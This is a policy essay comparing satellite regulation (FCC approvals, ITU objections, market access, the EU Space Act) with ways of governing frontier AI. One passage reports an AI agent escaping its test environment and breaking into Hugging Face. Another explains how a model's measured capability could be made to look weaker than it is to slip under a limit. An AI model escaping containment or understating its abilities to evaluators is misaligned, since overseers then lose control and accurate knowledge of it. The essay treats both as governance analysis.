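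The decision has a reasonable defence. The new orbits were lower, so a failed satellite would come down sooner, and SpaceX agreed to lower its existing satellites too. The FCC also kept control of the riskier half of the plan. But a company learns little from an approval stage if it can pass with evidence about an old product.

The condition on Starmind is even weaker. SpaceX must submit a final debris plan to the FCC before it can use the four upper bands, but it does not have to show that its first satellites in the lower bands worked, came down on time or stayed out of other operators' way. The FCC could have approved 10,000 satellites below 600 km and made approval of the next 90,000 depend on the failure rate of the first 10,000. SpaceX would have lost little, since it can't launch 100,000 satellites quickly.

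### Capability thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks are gates too, because they require safeguards before a company releases a dangerous model. Under its framework, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

A limit like the FCC's works by allowing some failures and counting them. This approach suits satellites because the first few dead ones do little damage. It could also work for AI-assisted fraud, where a company can detect cases and tighten its safeguards. It would be reckless for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, because the first failure could be catastrophic. For such a model, the company has to predict the danger from tests, which is much less reliable than counting dead satellites.

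A threshold also needs a rule about changes to the model. After testing, a developer may train a model further, connect it to new tools or let it work unsupervised for longer. Any of these can make it more dangerous, just as a new satellite design can fail in ways the old one did not. A developer that wants to rely on earlier tests should have to show that those tests still apply.

### Staged access

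Developers can also release a model to a few users first and watch what happens. In 2019, OpenAI instead staged the release of GPT-2, an early language model, by size because it worried people would use the model to produce fake news. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but OpenAI could not reverse any step because it had published the weights.

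Staging works better for hosted models, since the company can withdraw access. A trial like GPT-5.6's first weeks with selected partners can reveal common problems but easily miss rare ones. Suppose 1,000 customers use a model and none misuses it seriously. If the true rate of serious misuse were 3 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The trial therefore can't confidently rule out a rate just below 3 in 1,000, which would mean nearly 300,000 cases among 100 million users.

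The real uncertainty is greater because the first customers aren't typical. A company gives early access to businesses it trusts, while criminals get the model only at general release. Satellites are easier to approve in stages in this respect, because the ten-thousandth satellite of a design faces much the same conditions as the first.

A staged release should expand the kinds of users with access as well as their number. The company could pay security researchers to try to misuse the model as criminals would during the first stage. It should also say in advance what would stop the next stage. Otherwise, it will be tempted to treat the end of the trial as the full release date.

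### A limit on capability itself

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on industry-wide limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would rise over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

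Their suggested measure, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is "perplexity". It measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word. For a passage of *N* words, where the model gave the actual words the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 64^(1/3), or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a capability limit would set a minimum perplexity for models without new safeguards.

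Perplexity is easy to calculate and requires no dangerous experiments. It also usually improves smoothly as developers use more computing power, so they can estimate before training whether a model will cross the limit. Results on tests of dangerous skills are harder to predict, because a model can fail a task in one version and do it well in the next.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This training can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

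A company near the limit could game the measure by making its model look worse than it is. It could make the model's probabilities less confident without changing their order. The model would still choose the same most likely word each time, and so could write the same answers, but its perplexity would rise. Inspectors could prevent this by testing the original model themselves on text the company had never seen, but that would not solve the problem that reinforcement learning poses.

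Perplexity is also a poor guide to how a model's abilities compare with people's. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people did. By this measure, AI passed humans years before it could do most office work. A perplexity limit can slow the growth of one kind of ability, but it can't identify the point at which people would lose control.

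Object-years are a better measure because they count what does the damage. AI has no single equivalent, so companies would probably need several limits together. These would cover perplexity and computing power during training, then results on tests of dangerous skills and of how long a model can work alone. A company could still game each measure, but gaming all of them at once would be harder. Using the SAFE AI Act's proposed power to limit how fast capabilities grow would raise the same measurement problem.

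### Who measures and who can waive

A gate is only as strong as the people who operate it.

| Gate | Who measures | Who can waive it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on dead Starlinks | SpaceX, with radar as a check | FCC | Apparently never reached |
| Deferral of later Starlinks | FCC | FCC | Half the satellites approved after three years, the rest deferred in January 2026 |
| Debris plan for Starmind's upper bands | SpaceX writes it, the FCC reviews it | FCC | Not yet tested |
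| OpenAI's standard for releasing models | OpenAI | OpenAI | Stopped GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic's pledge on training | Anthropic | Anthropic | Dropped in February 2026 |

Some approval requirements have held back deployments, at least for a while, but only when the company could wait without losing much. The FCC kept three quarters of the second-generation Starlink satellites on the ground for three years, while SpaceX had thousands of others to launch. OpenAI had another new model on sale when it gave up GPT-6.1 Astra. No AI company has yet held back a model for long while competitors overtook it.

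Although the FCC often relaxes its conditions, they have an important advantage over those AI companies set for themselves, because a licensee can't change them on its own. When Amazon wanted more time, it had to apply publicly and explain its delays. Its main rival could object, and the FCC had to answer the objections in writing. An AI company can usually relax its own conditions by revising a document. Even where it has to publish the change, as in California, nobody outside the company has to agree to it.

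An industry agreement on capability limits would need an outside body to run the tests and decide whether safeguards are adequate. Companies judging each other would have reason to be lenient in the hope of similar treatment, or harsh to delay a rival. The body would also need a penalty it was willing to use. It would be unlikely to ban a leading company's model permanently, for the same reason that the FCC did not ground Amazon's remaining satellites. A more credible penalty would be to restrict the model to a small group of customers until the company showed that its safeguards work.

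## International coordination and the states that objected

Other states get one formal chance to object to a satellite system, when its licensing state files it with the ITU. The ITU's procedure protects radio signals fairly well. States with other complaints, such as China and Iran, have had much less success. China's space station had to maneuver to avoid two Starlink satellites, and Starlink operated in Iran without the government's permission.

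### How far an objection goes

If the ITU keeps to its usual timetable, it will publish Kenya's September 2027 request for Beta by January 2028, and Brazil will then have until May to respond on behalf of Alpha. *Radioreglement 1979* (2023), Overheid.nl's official Dutch copy of the ITU's Radio Regulations, requires Brazil to identify which of its own frequencies Beta would affect and to suggest a solution if it can.

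If Brazil doesn't reply by the deadline, the ITU treats it as unaffected. Brazil then loses the right to complain about interference from Beta and has to make sure that Alpha doesn't interfere with Beta. Alpha therefore loses the benefit of its earlier filing date, at least against Beta. The ITU sends a reminder 45 days before the deadline, but the rule still favours countries with enough engineers to check every filing.

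If Brazil objects, the two countries negotiate. They can ask the ITU to calculate the interference, but its conclusions don't bind them. In *Dispute Resolution under the ITU Agreements*, Jakhu calls the process "merely a bilateral negotiation" and says the earlier state has no legal duty to accommodate the later one.

If the talks fail, Kenya cannot ask the ITU to enter Beta in the Master Register until July 2028, six months after publication. The ITU checks whether Beta would probably cause harmful interference to Alpha and, if so, returns the request. Kenya can then resubmit it and insist, under No. 11.41 of the Radio Regulations. The ITU must then record Beta, with a note naming Brazil as a country that has not agreed. Kenya only has to state that it tried and failed to reach an agreement, according to the ITU's *Notification and recording of frequency assignments*.

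An unresolved objection can't keep Beta out of the register or out of orbit. It becomes useful to Brazil once both systems are working, because Beta, as the later one, has to stop any harmful interference that Brazil reports. If Kenya doesn't make Beta stop the interference, the Radio Regulations Board, a panel of twelve experts elected by ITU members, can cancel Beta's entry. Beta would lose its international recognition, but its satellites would stay in orbit, and the ITU can't switch them off.

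Brazil also has to build Alpha to keep the benefit of its objection. If Alpha misses its deadline to begin service, the ITU reviews the finding against Beta.

The ITU acknowledged in October 2026 that large constellations raise wider questions about the sustainable use of orbits, but its radio mandate doesn't cover those questions. So Brazil can't object that Beta will crowd Alpha's altitude, leave trails in telescope images or take more than a fair share of space. A country with no satellites, ground transmitters or radio telescopes has no basis to object, because it has no frequencies to protect.

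Radio astronomers have more legal protection than astronomers who use visible light. The Radio Regulations require states to protect radio telescopes in certain frequency bands, but only urge them to take practicable steps in neighbouring bands. The regulations don't cover sunlight reflecting off satellites.

### China's complaint about near misses

China's space station manoeuvred to avoid a Starlink satellite on 1 July 2021 and another on 21 October, with three astronauts aboard each time. SpaceNews reported that both satellites had dropped well below their usual altitude, apparently to leave orbit at the end of their service.

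China sent a note about the incidents to the UN in December. Pekingnology's *China Space Station conducted evasive manoeuvres to avoid collisions* quotes the note's complaint that the second satellite was "continuously manoeuvring" and that "the manoeuvre strategy was unknown". In the note, China also pointed out that the United States was responsible for SpaceX under the Outer Space Treaty. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman then accused the United States of ignoring its treaty obligations, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China slams US after space station's close encounters with Elon Musk's satellites* (2021).

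The United States replied in January 2022 that its military trackers had found no significant probability of a collision in either case. It said it would have warned China directly if they had found one, and that it knew of no attempt by China to raise the matter before the note. China answered in February that it had emailed the American side after the incidents and received no reply.

China's complaint ended without an investigation or a ruling. Byers and Boley concluded there was too little information to say who was at fault. They thought the two operators probably used different criteria for deciding when to move, or had no effective way to contact each other. No rule defines how close is too close, so China could sincerely see a danger where the United States saw none. Byers and Boley want international right-of-way rules, because otherwise each operator has a reason to save fuel and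 wait for the other to move first.

When China made its own huge filings four years later, the media called it hypocritical, according to Pearls and Irritations. The filings give China some bargaining power that its complaint did not, because later American systems in the same bands may have to coordinate with the Chinese ones.

### Iran's complaint about Starlink

Iran had a much stronger legal case, because its complaint was about radio. Under the Radio Regulations, a private company or person needs a licence from the local government to operate a transmitter such as a Starlink dish, and Iran had not licensed any. It said people had smuggled dishes into the country and used subscriptions registered to addresses abroad. Iran complained mainly against Norway, which had filed the relevant Starlink systems with the ITU, and also against the United States.

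The ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* gives the Radio Regulations Board's findings since it took up the case in March 2023. Norway and the United States argued that Starlink's contracts already restricted where customers could use the service. The United States added that an operator could not practically check the location of every dish. The Board was unconvinced. It noted in 2024 that users in Iran saw a warning in English and Persian, so Starlink evidently knew where they were. In 2025 it noted that Starlink had recently disabled more than 2,500 dishes in another area.

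The Board decided that Norway and SpaceX had to act even if Iran had not located each dish. An operator that could find and disable unauthorised dishes had to do so. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026), an advocacy group's case against Iran's complaint, claims that the Board agreed with Norway and required only case-by-case action against specific terminals. This contradicts the Board's 2025 conclusion that the duty to act "was not conditional" on Iran's ability to provide information about the terminals.

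ASL19 argues more convincingly that a wider duty could cut off legitimate internet users. Iran's government has repeatedly shut down the internet during protests, and Starlink is one of the few ways around a shutdown.

In March 2026 the Board found that Norway had broken the rules, but that the Board itself had no power to suspend Starlink's frequencies as a penalty. The United States said the Board was exceeding its mandate. Iran asked for a suspension again at the Board's next meeting, which ended on 3 July. The ITU recorded that neither Norway nor the United States had replied and that the case had made no progress since 2023.

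Iran therefore won the legal argument but gained almost nothing in eleven meetings. The Board will report the problem to the ITU's 2027 conference in Shanghai, where Norway and the United States can oppose a stronger rule. The Board would have had no more power to enforce a democratic government's complaint, though many people will be glad that the Iranian government failed.

### The UN space committee

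The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space can discuss the problems that fall outside the ITU's mandate. It drafted the Outer Space Treaty and four later treaties, the last in 1979. It has more than 100 members and decides by consensus. A single country can license a million satellites, but a proposal to limit them would fail if any member formally objected.

Consensus has an advantage because countries are more likely to follow rules they have accepted. A majority of states without satellites could hardly force the United States to obey a limit it had voted against. But consensus is slow and tends to produce weak rules. In 2019, after about nine years of work, the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space adopted 21 voluntary guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space.

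Astronomers have made some progress in the committee. In 2024 it agreed to put "dark and quiet skies", meaning protection from reflected light and radio noise, on its scientific subcommittee's agenda from 2025 to 2029. Delegates can share measurements and recommend good practice, but the agenda item doesn't commit anyone to a brightness limit. SpaceX doesn't have to launch the first Starmind satellite until 2033, so the committee has time to agree on something first, but the United States would have to consent.

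Legal scholars have proposed stronger rules. Koplow, in *Large Constellations of Small Satellites*, recommends a mixture of binding and voluntary standards for sharing crowded orbits and accommodating other users of space. Byers and Boley suggest negotiating at the UN, through the space agencies' debris committee or in a separate process, and point to civil aviation and shipping as successes. Those examples are only partly encouraging, because a country can refuse to let an unsafe aircraft land or ship dock, but a satellite doesn't need the country's permission to pass overhead.

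### Why radio coordination works

The ITU has little power to punish anyone, but operators mostly follow its rules on interference, largely because interference hurts both sides.

If Alpha and Beta split the 10% of the time when their satellites line up, each carries 95% of what it could carry alone. Suppose Alpha breaks the agreement and also transmits during Beta's half. The two signals garble each other, so Beta drops to 90%, but Alpha gains nothing because its own customers can't use the garbled signal either. If Beta retaliates by transmitting during Alpha's half, Alpha drops to 90% too.

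| What the operators do | Alpha's capacity | Beta's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the split | 95% | 95% |
| Alpha also transmits in Beta's half | 95% | 90% |
| Both transmit all the time | 90% | 90% |

Alpha gains nothing by cheating and risks losing 5%, assuming the signals are about equally strong. If Alpha's were much stronger, its customers could still receive them during Beta's half, so Alpha would gain up to 5% at Beta's expense and Beta could do little in return.

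Engineers can also measure interference, which makes it harder to deny. A state can report it online. The ITU then investigates and contacts the government responsible, and it can ask monitoring stations to help find the source. In one recent case, Britain reported interference with a BBC shortwave frequency. China monitored the frequency and found only the BBC's signal. Britain had also checked it daily since 26 March 2026 and found no interference. The Board thanked both countries for cooperating.

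The system works much less well when a country causes interference deliberately. In the ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*, the Board again urges Russia to stop interference with satellite navigation in Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania. Russia has complained in turn that someone in Ukraine was deliberately jamming one of its television satellites. Both kinds of interference can be measured, but a country at war may still think the interference is worthwhile. Retaliation then adds to the interference instead of ending it.

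Astronomers can measure the harm to their images very precisely, but they have nothing to bargain with. A telescope only receives light, so it can't interfere with a satellite, and the operator loses nothing when an observatory loses some data to a bright trail. Astronomers have to rely on the operator's goodwill or on a government that will make dimming a condition of the licence.

States without satellites can't offer to move a satellite or share a frequency, so an operator loses nothing in orbit by ignoring them. They can still refuse to let the operator serve customers on their territory.

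### AI risks that rivals could coordinate

Rival states could use the same approach for AI risks that threaten both and that both can measure, as long as each has something it can withhold if the other cheats.

| Risk | Would both sides lose? | Can they measure it? | What could one side withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio interference | Usually | Yes | Its own restraint |
| AI agents breaking into foreign computers by accident | Yes | Often, from computer logs | Its own warnings and help |
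| AI help with biological weapons | Yes | Partly, with tests before release | Its own test methods and results |
| Loss of control over an advanced model | Yes | Poorly | Its own restraint, if the other side could check it |
| One country using AI to gain a military lead | No | Poorly | Its own restraint, if the other side could check it |

Accidental break-ins by AI agents most closely resemble radio interference. When GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, both the developer and the victim were American companies. If the victim had been a hospital in China, the hospital could have saved its logs, the Chinese government could have passed them to the American government, and the developer could have shut the agent down. Each country would want the same help if the other's agent escaped.

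An agreement could require each government to name a contact who is always available, preserve the evidence and stop a reported intrusion at once. The two governments wouldn't have to agree on how dangerous AI is in general. But intruders often hide by working through other people's computers, and a government could pretend a deliberate attack was an accident. The agreement would also work badly for open-weight models, which the developer can't shut down.

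Biological weapons are harder to deal with. A disease that started in China or the United States could spread to the other, so both have a strong interest in preventing an attack. Testers can compare how well amateurs do with and without a model's help, but the test questions may themselves reveal dangerous information. If China published an unsafe model, the United States would make matters worse by publishing another. They would do better to exchange test methods, and stop if either gave nothing useful in return.

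Losing control of AI would hurt both sides too, but governments disagree about how likely that is and have no accepted way to measure it. Each side may also fear being overtaken if it slows down. Radio coordination offers little guidance because an operator gains almost nothing by causing interference, while a country might gain a lot by secretly continuing to develop AI.

When staying out of an agreement carries no natural penalty, states can sometimes create one. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. An AI agreement could similarly deny advanced chips to countries that refused to join. This would work only if the main chip-producing countries joined, and it would put less pressure on a country that could make its own chips.

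### Institutes, summits and talks

Governments have made the most progress on measurement. In November 2024, government AI institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Union held the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco. The members included the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Members have since tested the same models together, partly to check whether their methods give consistent results. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Any later agreement would need common tests, but the network has no authority to stop a release.

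The AI summits have included China but produced only voluntary promises. At Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. A year later, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that set no binding limits. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

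In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue among governments. The panel can help states agree on the evidence, but neither it nor the dialogue can make rules for AI developers.

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting set up a system for reporting AI incidents or comparing tests, and the two countries still had no binding agreement on frontier models in early December 2026. The prospects for one were poor. President Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although he accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

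### When the law punishes coordination

Satellite companies have a legal duty to cooperate with their rivals. The Radio Regulations require states to make "every possible mutual effort" to resolve interference, and the companies' engineers do much of this work. The FCC has also long required operators that share a band to coordinate in good faith.

AI companies that talk about slowing down may be sued for it. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had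 said that safety work need not wait for one.

The suit looks weak if it relies only on public statements. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but the Supreme Court held in *Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting an actual agreement, not just similar behavior by competitors. Companies may also jointly ask the government to regulate them.

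A private agreement to delay new models would be much riskier for the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that it could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to hold back better models for safety would face a similar objection.

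The law has some reason to treat radio coordination differently from an agreement to slow AI development. Radio coordination lets both operators serve more customers, while an AI slowdown would keep better products from customers, at least for a time. If SpaceX and Amazon agreed to launch fewer satellites to keep prices high, they would break the law too. Governments also supervise radio coordination and limit it to a technical problem.

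AI companies could cooperate within similar limits by sharing test methods and warning each other about jailbreaks or escaped agents. A 2015 law that let companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law is a good precedent. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most antitrust experts who answered a question from the Chamber in November 2026 opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing safety information.

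The capability limits that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed go much further, because competitors would agree on which models they may build. Congress could avoid most of the antitrust problem by setting the limits itself, or by telling a regulator to set them after consulting the companies. A company that follows a legal limit isn't conspiring with its rivals. The limit would also bind a company that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

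## Market access as a check by other states

A foreign satellite operator needs a state's permission, called market access, to serve users on that state's territory. Without it, the operator can't lawfully sell subscriptions there, connect customers' dishes or build the ground stations that link satellites to the internet. This lets the state control local service, but it can't stop the operator from deploying the constellation or flying satellites overhead.

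A government can enforce a refusal of market access by seizing dishes at customs, shutting ground stations and blocking payments. It can also tell the operator to switch off dishes in the country, but if the operator doesn't comply, smuggled dishes keep working, as Iran found.

### Terms in India, South Africa and Brazil

India has used its market to win a lot of control over service. SpaceX began taking orders for Starlink there before it had a licence, and in November 2021 the government told it to stop. SpaceX refunded the customers and did not get its main telecoms licence until June 2025. Under security rules from the previous month, satellite operators must:

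- route Indian users' traffic through ground stations in India and keep their data there
- let the authorities intercept communications
- cut off a particular user or area when the government orders it
- buy at least 20% of their ground equipment from Indian suppliers within five years

At the start of 2026, SpaceX was still waiting for spectrum and final security clearance and had not begun selling the service. None of these terms limits how many Starlink satellites cross India or how bright they are.

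South Africa's dispute with SpaceX is about ownership. The country's licensing rules require telecoms companies to be 30% owned by groups that apartheid disadvantaged, and SpaceX does not sell shares in its local subsidiaries. In December 2025 the communications minister told the regulator to accept investment in local development as an alternative, but the regulator still had to change its rules before SpaceX could apply that way. Several neighbouring countries had meanwhile licensed Starlink, so much of the harm from the delay fell on South Africans without good internet.

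Brazil has shown that a state gains power over an operator once the operator has customers and equipment there. In August 2024 a Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block X, Musk's social network, and froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to cover X's fines. Starlink first told the telecoms regulator that it would not block X while the accounts were frozen, but it gave in within days. It had about 250,000 Brazilian customers and a network of ground stations, and the regulator could have revoked its licence.

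### What a refusal costs the operator

An operator will accept a condition if meeting it costs less than leaving the country. Suppose it would cost SpaceX $200 million a year to make its satellites dimmer. The company would have to change the whole fleet, because it can't dim a satellite only for the minutes it spends over one country. A country where SpaceX makes $500 million a year in profit could insist on the change, while one where it makes $5 million could not, though it could probably insist on a local ground station that cost $1 million.

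Fifty such small countries would together be worth $250 million to SpaceX, enough to secure dimmer satellites if they all made the same threat. But if eleven of them dropped the threat, the rest would be worth only $195 million, and SpaceX would do better to leave those 39 markets than to dim its satellites. Each country would be tempted to drop the threat because its own people want the internet connection now.

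The threat to deny market access also has to be believable, and it is more believable when a state has another supplier. Taiwan would not waive its limits on foreign ownership for SpaceX, and its largest telecoms company turned to OneWeb. As Amazon Leo and the Chinese systems grow, small states should find it easier to bargain over service.

Starmind weakens this check because its satellites may not need foreign customers. SpaceX could use them to train its own models, or sell the computing power to a few American companies. The results could come down through ground stations in the United States and reach other countries through ordinary cables. A foreign government could block the AI service that ran on the satellites, as it would block a website, but SpaceX could then use the same satellites for other work.

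Other governments have some indirect leverage over SpaceX because it also sells Starlink broadband. They could make Starlink's licence depend on how SpaceX runs Starmind. That would not work against Starcloud, which has no broadband customers to lose.

### The EU Space Act

The EU is trying to use its market to influence how satellites are deployed as well as the service they provide. The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025, would make foreign operators that serve the EU follow rules on safety, cybersecurity and sustainability. The rules cover collisions, debris and light pollution, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026).

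Foreign operators would have to register with the EU through a process much like the one for European operators. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026), a progress report on the negotiations, describes a separate route for operators from countries whose rules the EU recognises as equivalent. The United States would struggle to show equivalence on light pollution because no American licensing agency considers it.

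The draft also reaches companies that sell data from satellites. Otherwise, according to *From Satellites to Data*, an analysis by the law firm E+H, an operator could stay outside the EU, ignore the rules and supply the same data. The March 2026 version applies only where the data is the sole service or a decisive part of it, and exempts research and education. *Space-Based Data Providers in the EU and U.S* (Oh Lam, 2026) objects that the term "space-based data provider" is defined circularly and leaves foreign firms uncertain. It is unclear whether Starmind would be covered, but the satellites would probably not count as a decisive part of a chatbot service, because users don't care whether the computer that answers them is in orbit or in Texas.

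The United States sent the European Commission its comments on the EU Space Act in November 2025, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026). A year later it sent a team to challenge the Act's reach beyond Europe and its demands for reciprocity, according to Faleti's *US Sends Team to Challenge Proposed EU Space Act Over Extraterritorial Reach* (2026). In *The EU Space Act Could Cost the U.S. Billions* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA recommends negotiating an equivalence decision to reduce the cost.

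Americans also suspect that the Act targets them. The Commission's original proposal set stricter duties for constellations of 1,000 satellites or more. Starlink is far above that threshold and Amazon is heading for it, while OneWeb, the largest European system, has 660 satellites. The suspicion is understandable, but the largest constellations do cause most of the collision risk and most of the trails in telescope images. Duties that increased with each satellite would serve the same purpose without a threshold just above the size of Europe's largest system.

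The proposed EU Space Act is not close to becoming law. In May 2026 ministers decided it was not ready and passed it to the Irish presidency, with issues including military satellites and foreign operators still unsettled, according to de Selding's *EU Council, as expected, sends proposed EU Space Act back*. The European Parliament's industry committee approved its own version in November by 72 votes to one. That version would limit each equivalence decision to four years, with a possible one-year renewal, and grant equivalence only to countries that open their markets to European operators. The member governments, which also have to agree, rejected a third rewrite in December, according to SatNews' *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026).

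### The FCC's plan to copy foreign restrictions

The United States also controls access to its market, and has granted it generously. About a quarter of the satellite systems that the FCC approved under its old rules have foreign licences, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Seeks Comment on Satellite Market Access Reciprocity*. Since 1997, when the United States and 49 other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) committed to open their satellite markets in various ways, the FCC has presumed that systems licensed by WTO members should have access. It applies a stricter test to systems licensed by non-members, asking whether American operators get a real chance to compete in the applicant's home market.

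In March 2026 the FCC asked the public whether that presumption still made sense, according to Cooley's *FCC’s Space Bureau Reassesses Satellite Market Access Reciprocity* (2026). The agency's notice cited barriers in Canada, India, South Korea and Brazil but emphasised the EU Space Act, according to Access Partnership, a consultancy. Chairman Brendan Carr told Politico that the FCC would "mirror the regulatory approach that Europe wants to take" if American companies didn't get fair treatment there, Broadband Breakfast reported.

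On 24 November Carr announced that the FCC would vote in December on a reciprocity proposal. The FCC would place the same types of restrictions on foreign operators that their home countries place on American ones, according to *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing* (Neenan, 2026). The FCC normally publishes its drafts three weeks before a meeting. As of early December, the commissioners had not voted. A yes vote would only open the proposal for comment, so the agency would have to vote again before any restriction took effect.

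Supporters of the plan argue that other governments have little reason to open their markets if their companies can serve Americans anyway. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, asks the FCC in *Comments to the FCC Regarding Satellite Market Access Reciprocity* (2026) to apply the stricter test to every foreign-licensed system. The International Center for Law & Economics wants the United States to keep favouring open access, but says openness is worth less if other countries don't reciprocate.

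Several companies and trade groups urged the FCC to be careful about retaliating, although SpaceX was slightly more open to it. There are good reasons for caution, since Americans already have few satellite broadband companies to choose from, and keeping foreign ones out would leave them with fewer. Retaliation could also spread, and SpaceX has more foreign customers to lose than any of its rivals.

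Copying a foreign rule also works as retaliation only if the rule treats foreign companies worse than domestic ones, for instance by limiting foreign ownership. If the EU required dimmer satellites from all operators, European operators would already comply, so the same rule in the United States would help astronomers and cost those operators nothing.

The plan may also conflict with trade law. The FCC notes that WTO members must treat similar services from all other members equally favourably, and restrictions that differ by home country are hard to reconcile with that duty. In practice the United States risks little, because the WTO's appeals body has not functioned since 2019.

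### AI models that came late to Europe

The EU's AI Act already imposes duties on any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The Space Act would do the same for satellite operators.

Some companies have responded to European rules by delaying releases in Europe, usually by a few months. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans in March 2023 and to EU users in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU in February 2025, more than two months after its American launch. Apple held back its AI features for iPhones in the EU until April 2025, about five months after their American release, and blamed a European competition law. The companies eventually released these products in the EU because the market was worth entering.

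Meta went further with some open-weight models. Its licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, gave people and companies based in the EU no right to use the versions that could process images. Llama 4's licence had a similar exclusion. But other people reposted the files, so anyone in Europe could download them. The exclusion therefore kept law-abiding European companies from building on the models but did not prevent criminals from using them.

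### National bans on AI services

In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and a form that Europeans could use to keep their data out of training. These concessions were cheap, like the $1 million ground station, so the loss of one medium-sized market was enough to make OpenAI agree to them.

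The same regulator had less success with DeepSeek in January 2025. The Chinese developer replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but DeepSeek had published its models' weights, so other companies could run them on European computers. The ban helped with the regulator's complaint about personal data going to China, but it did not affect what people could do with the model.

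In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Both countries lifted their blocks within weeks, after the company restricted the feature and promised further safeguards. While the blocks lasted, users in other countries could still make such images of people in Indonesia and Malaysia and send them there.

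### American pressure against foreign AI rules

The FCC's threat has a close parallel in digital trade. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. That December the US trade representative named European companies, including Mistral, France's leading AI developer, that could face fees or restrictions in response to EU rules.

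It is hard to tell how much this pressure has achieved. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, but many European companies had also asked for a delay. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force.

American pressure is likely to be more effective on AI than on satellites, because other countries depend on American chips and models. The United States can also cut off foreigners' access to a model, as it did when it restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026. A country bargaining over market access has to consider that the other side may withdraw the service.

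### Harms that reach a country anyway

Refusing a service protects people from harms that come through the service. It does little about harms that start elsewhere.

| Harm | Does refusing the service protect the country? |
|---|---|
| Radio interference from dishes in the country | Yes, if the dishes go off |
| Debris, trails in telescope images, metals in the air | No |
| A chatbot's bad advice to local children | Mostly, though some will get around a block |
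| Local users' personal data going abroad | Mostly |
| Fake sexual images of local people | Only those that local users would have made |
| Fraud and cyberattacks by users elsewhere | No |
| An epidemic that someone started with a model's help | No |
| Misuse of copied open weights | No |

Refusing a model market access can even make a cyberattack worse. Suppose a country bans a hosted model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Criminals abroad can still use it to break into the country's hospitals, which can't use it to find and fix the flaws first. The government would do better to let selected defenders use the model while keeping it from the general public.

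A market access condition can protect a country from these harms if it changes what the developer does everywhere. This is easier to achieve with satellites, because the same satellite crosses Europe and the Pacific, and dimming it for one market dims it for all. A developer of a hosted model, however, can easily apply stricter safeguards only to European users, which would let a fraudster in another country use the weaker version against Europeans.

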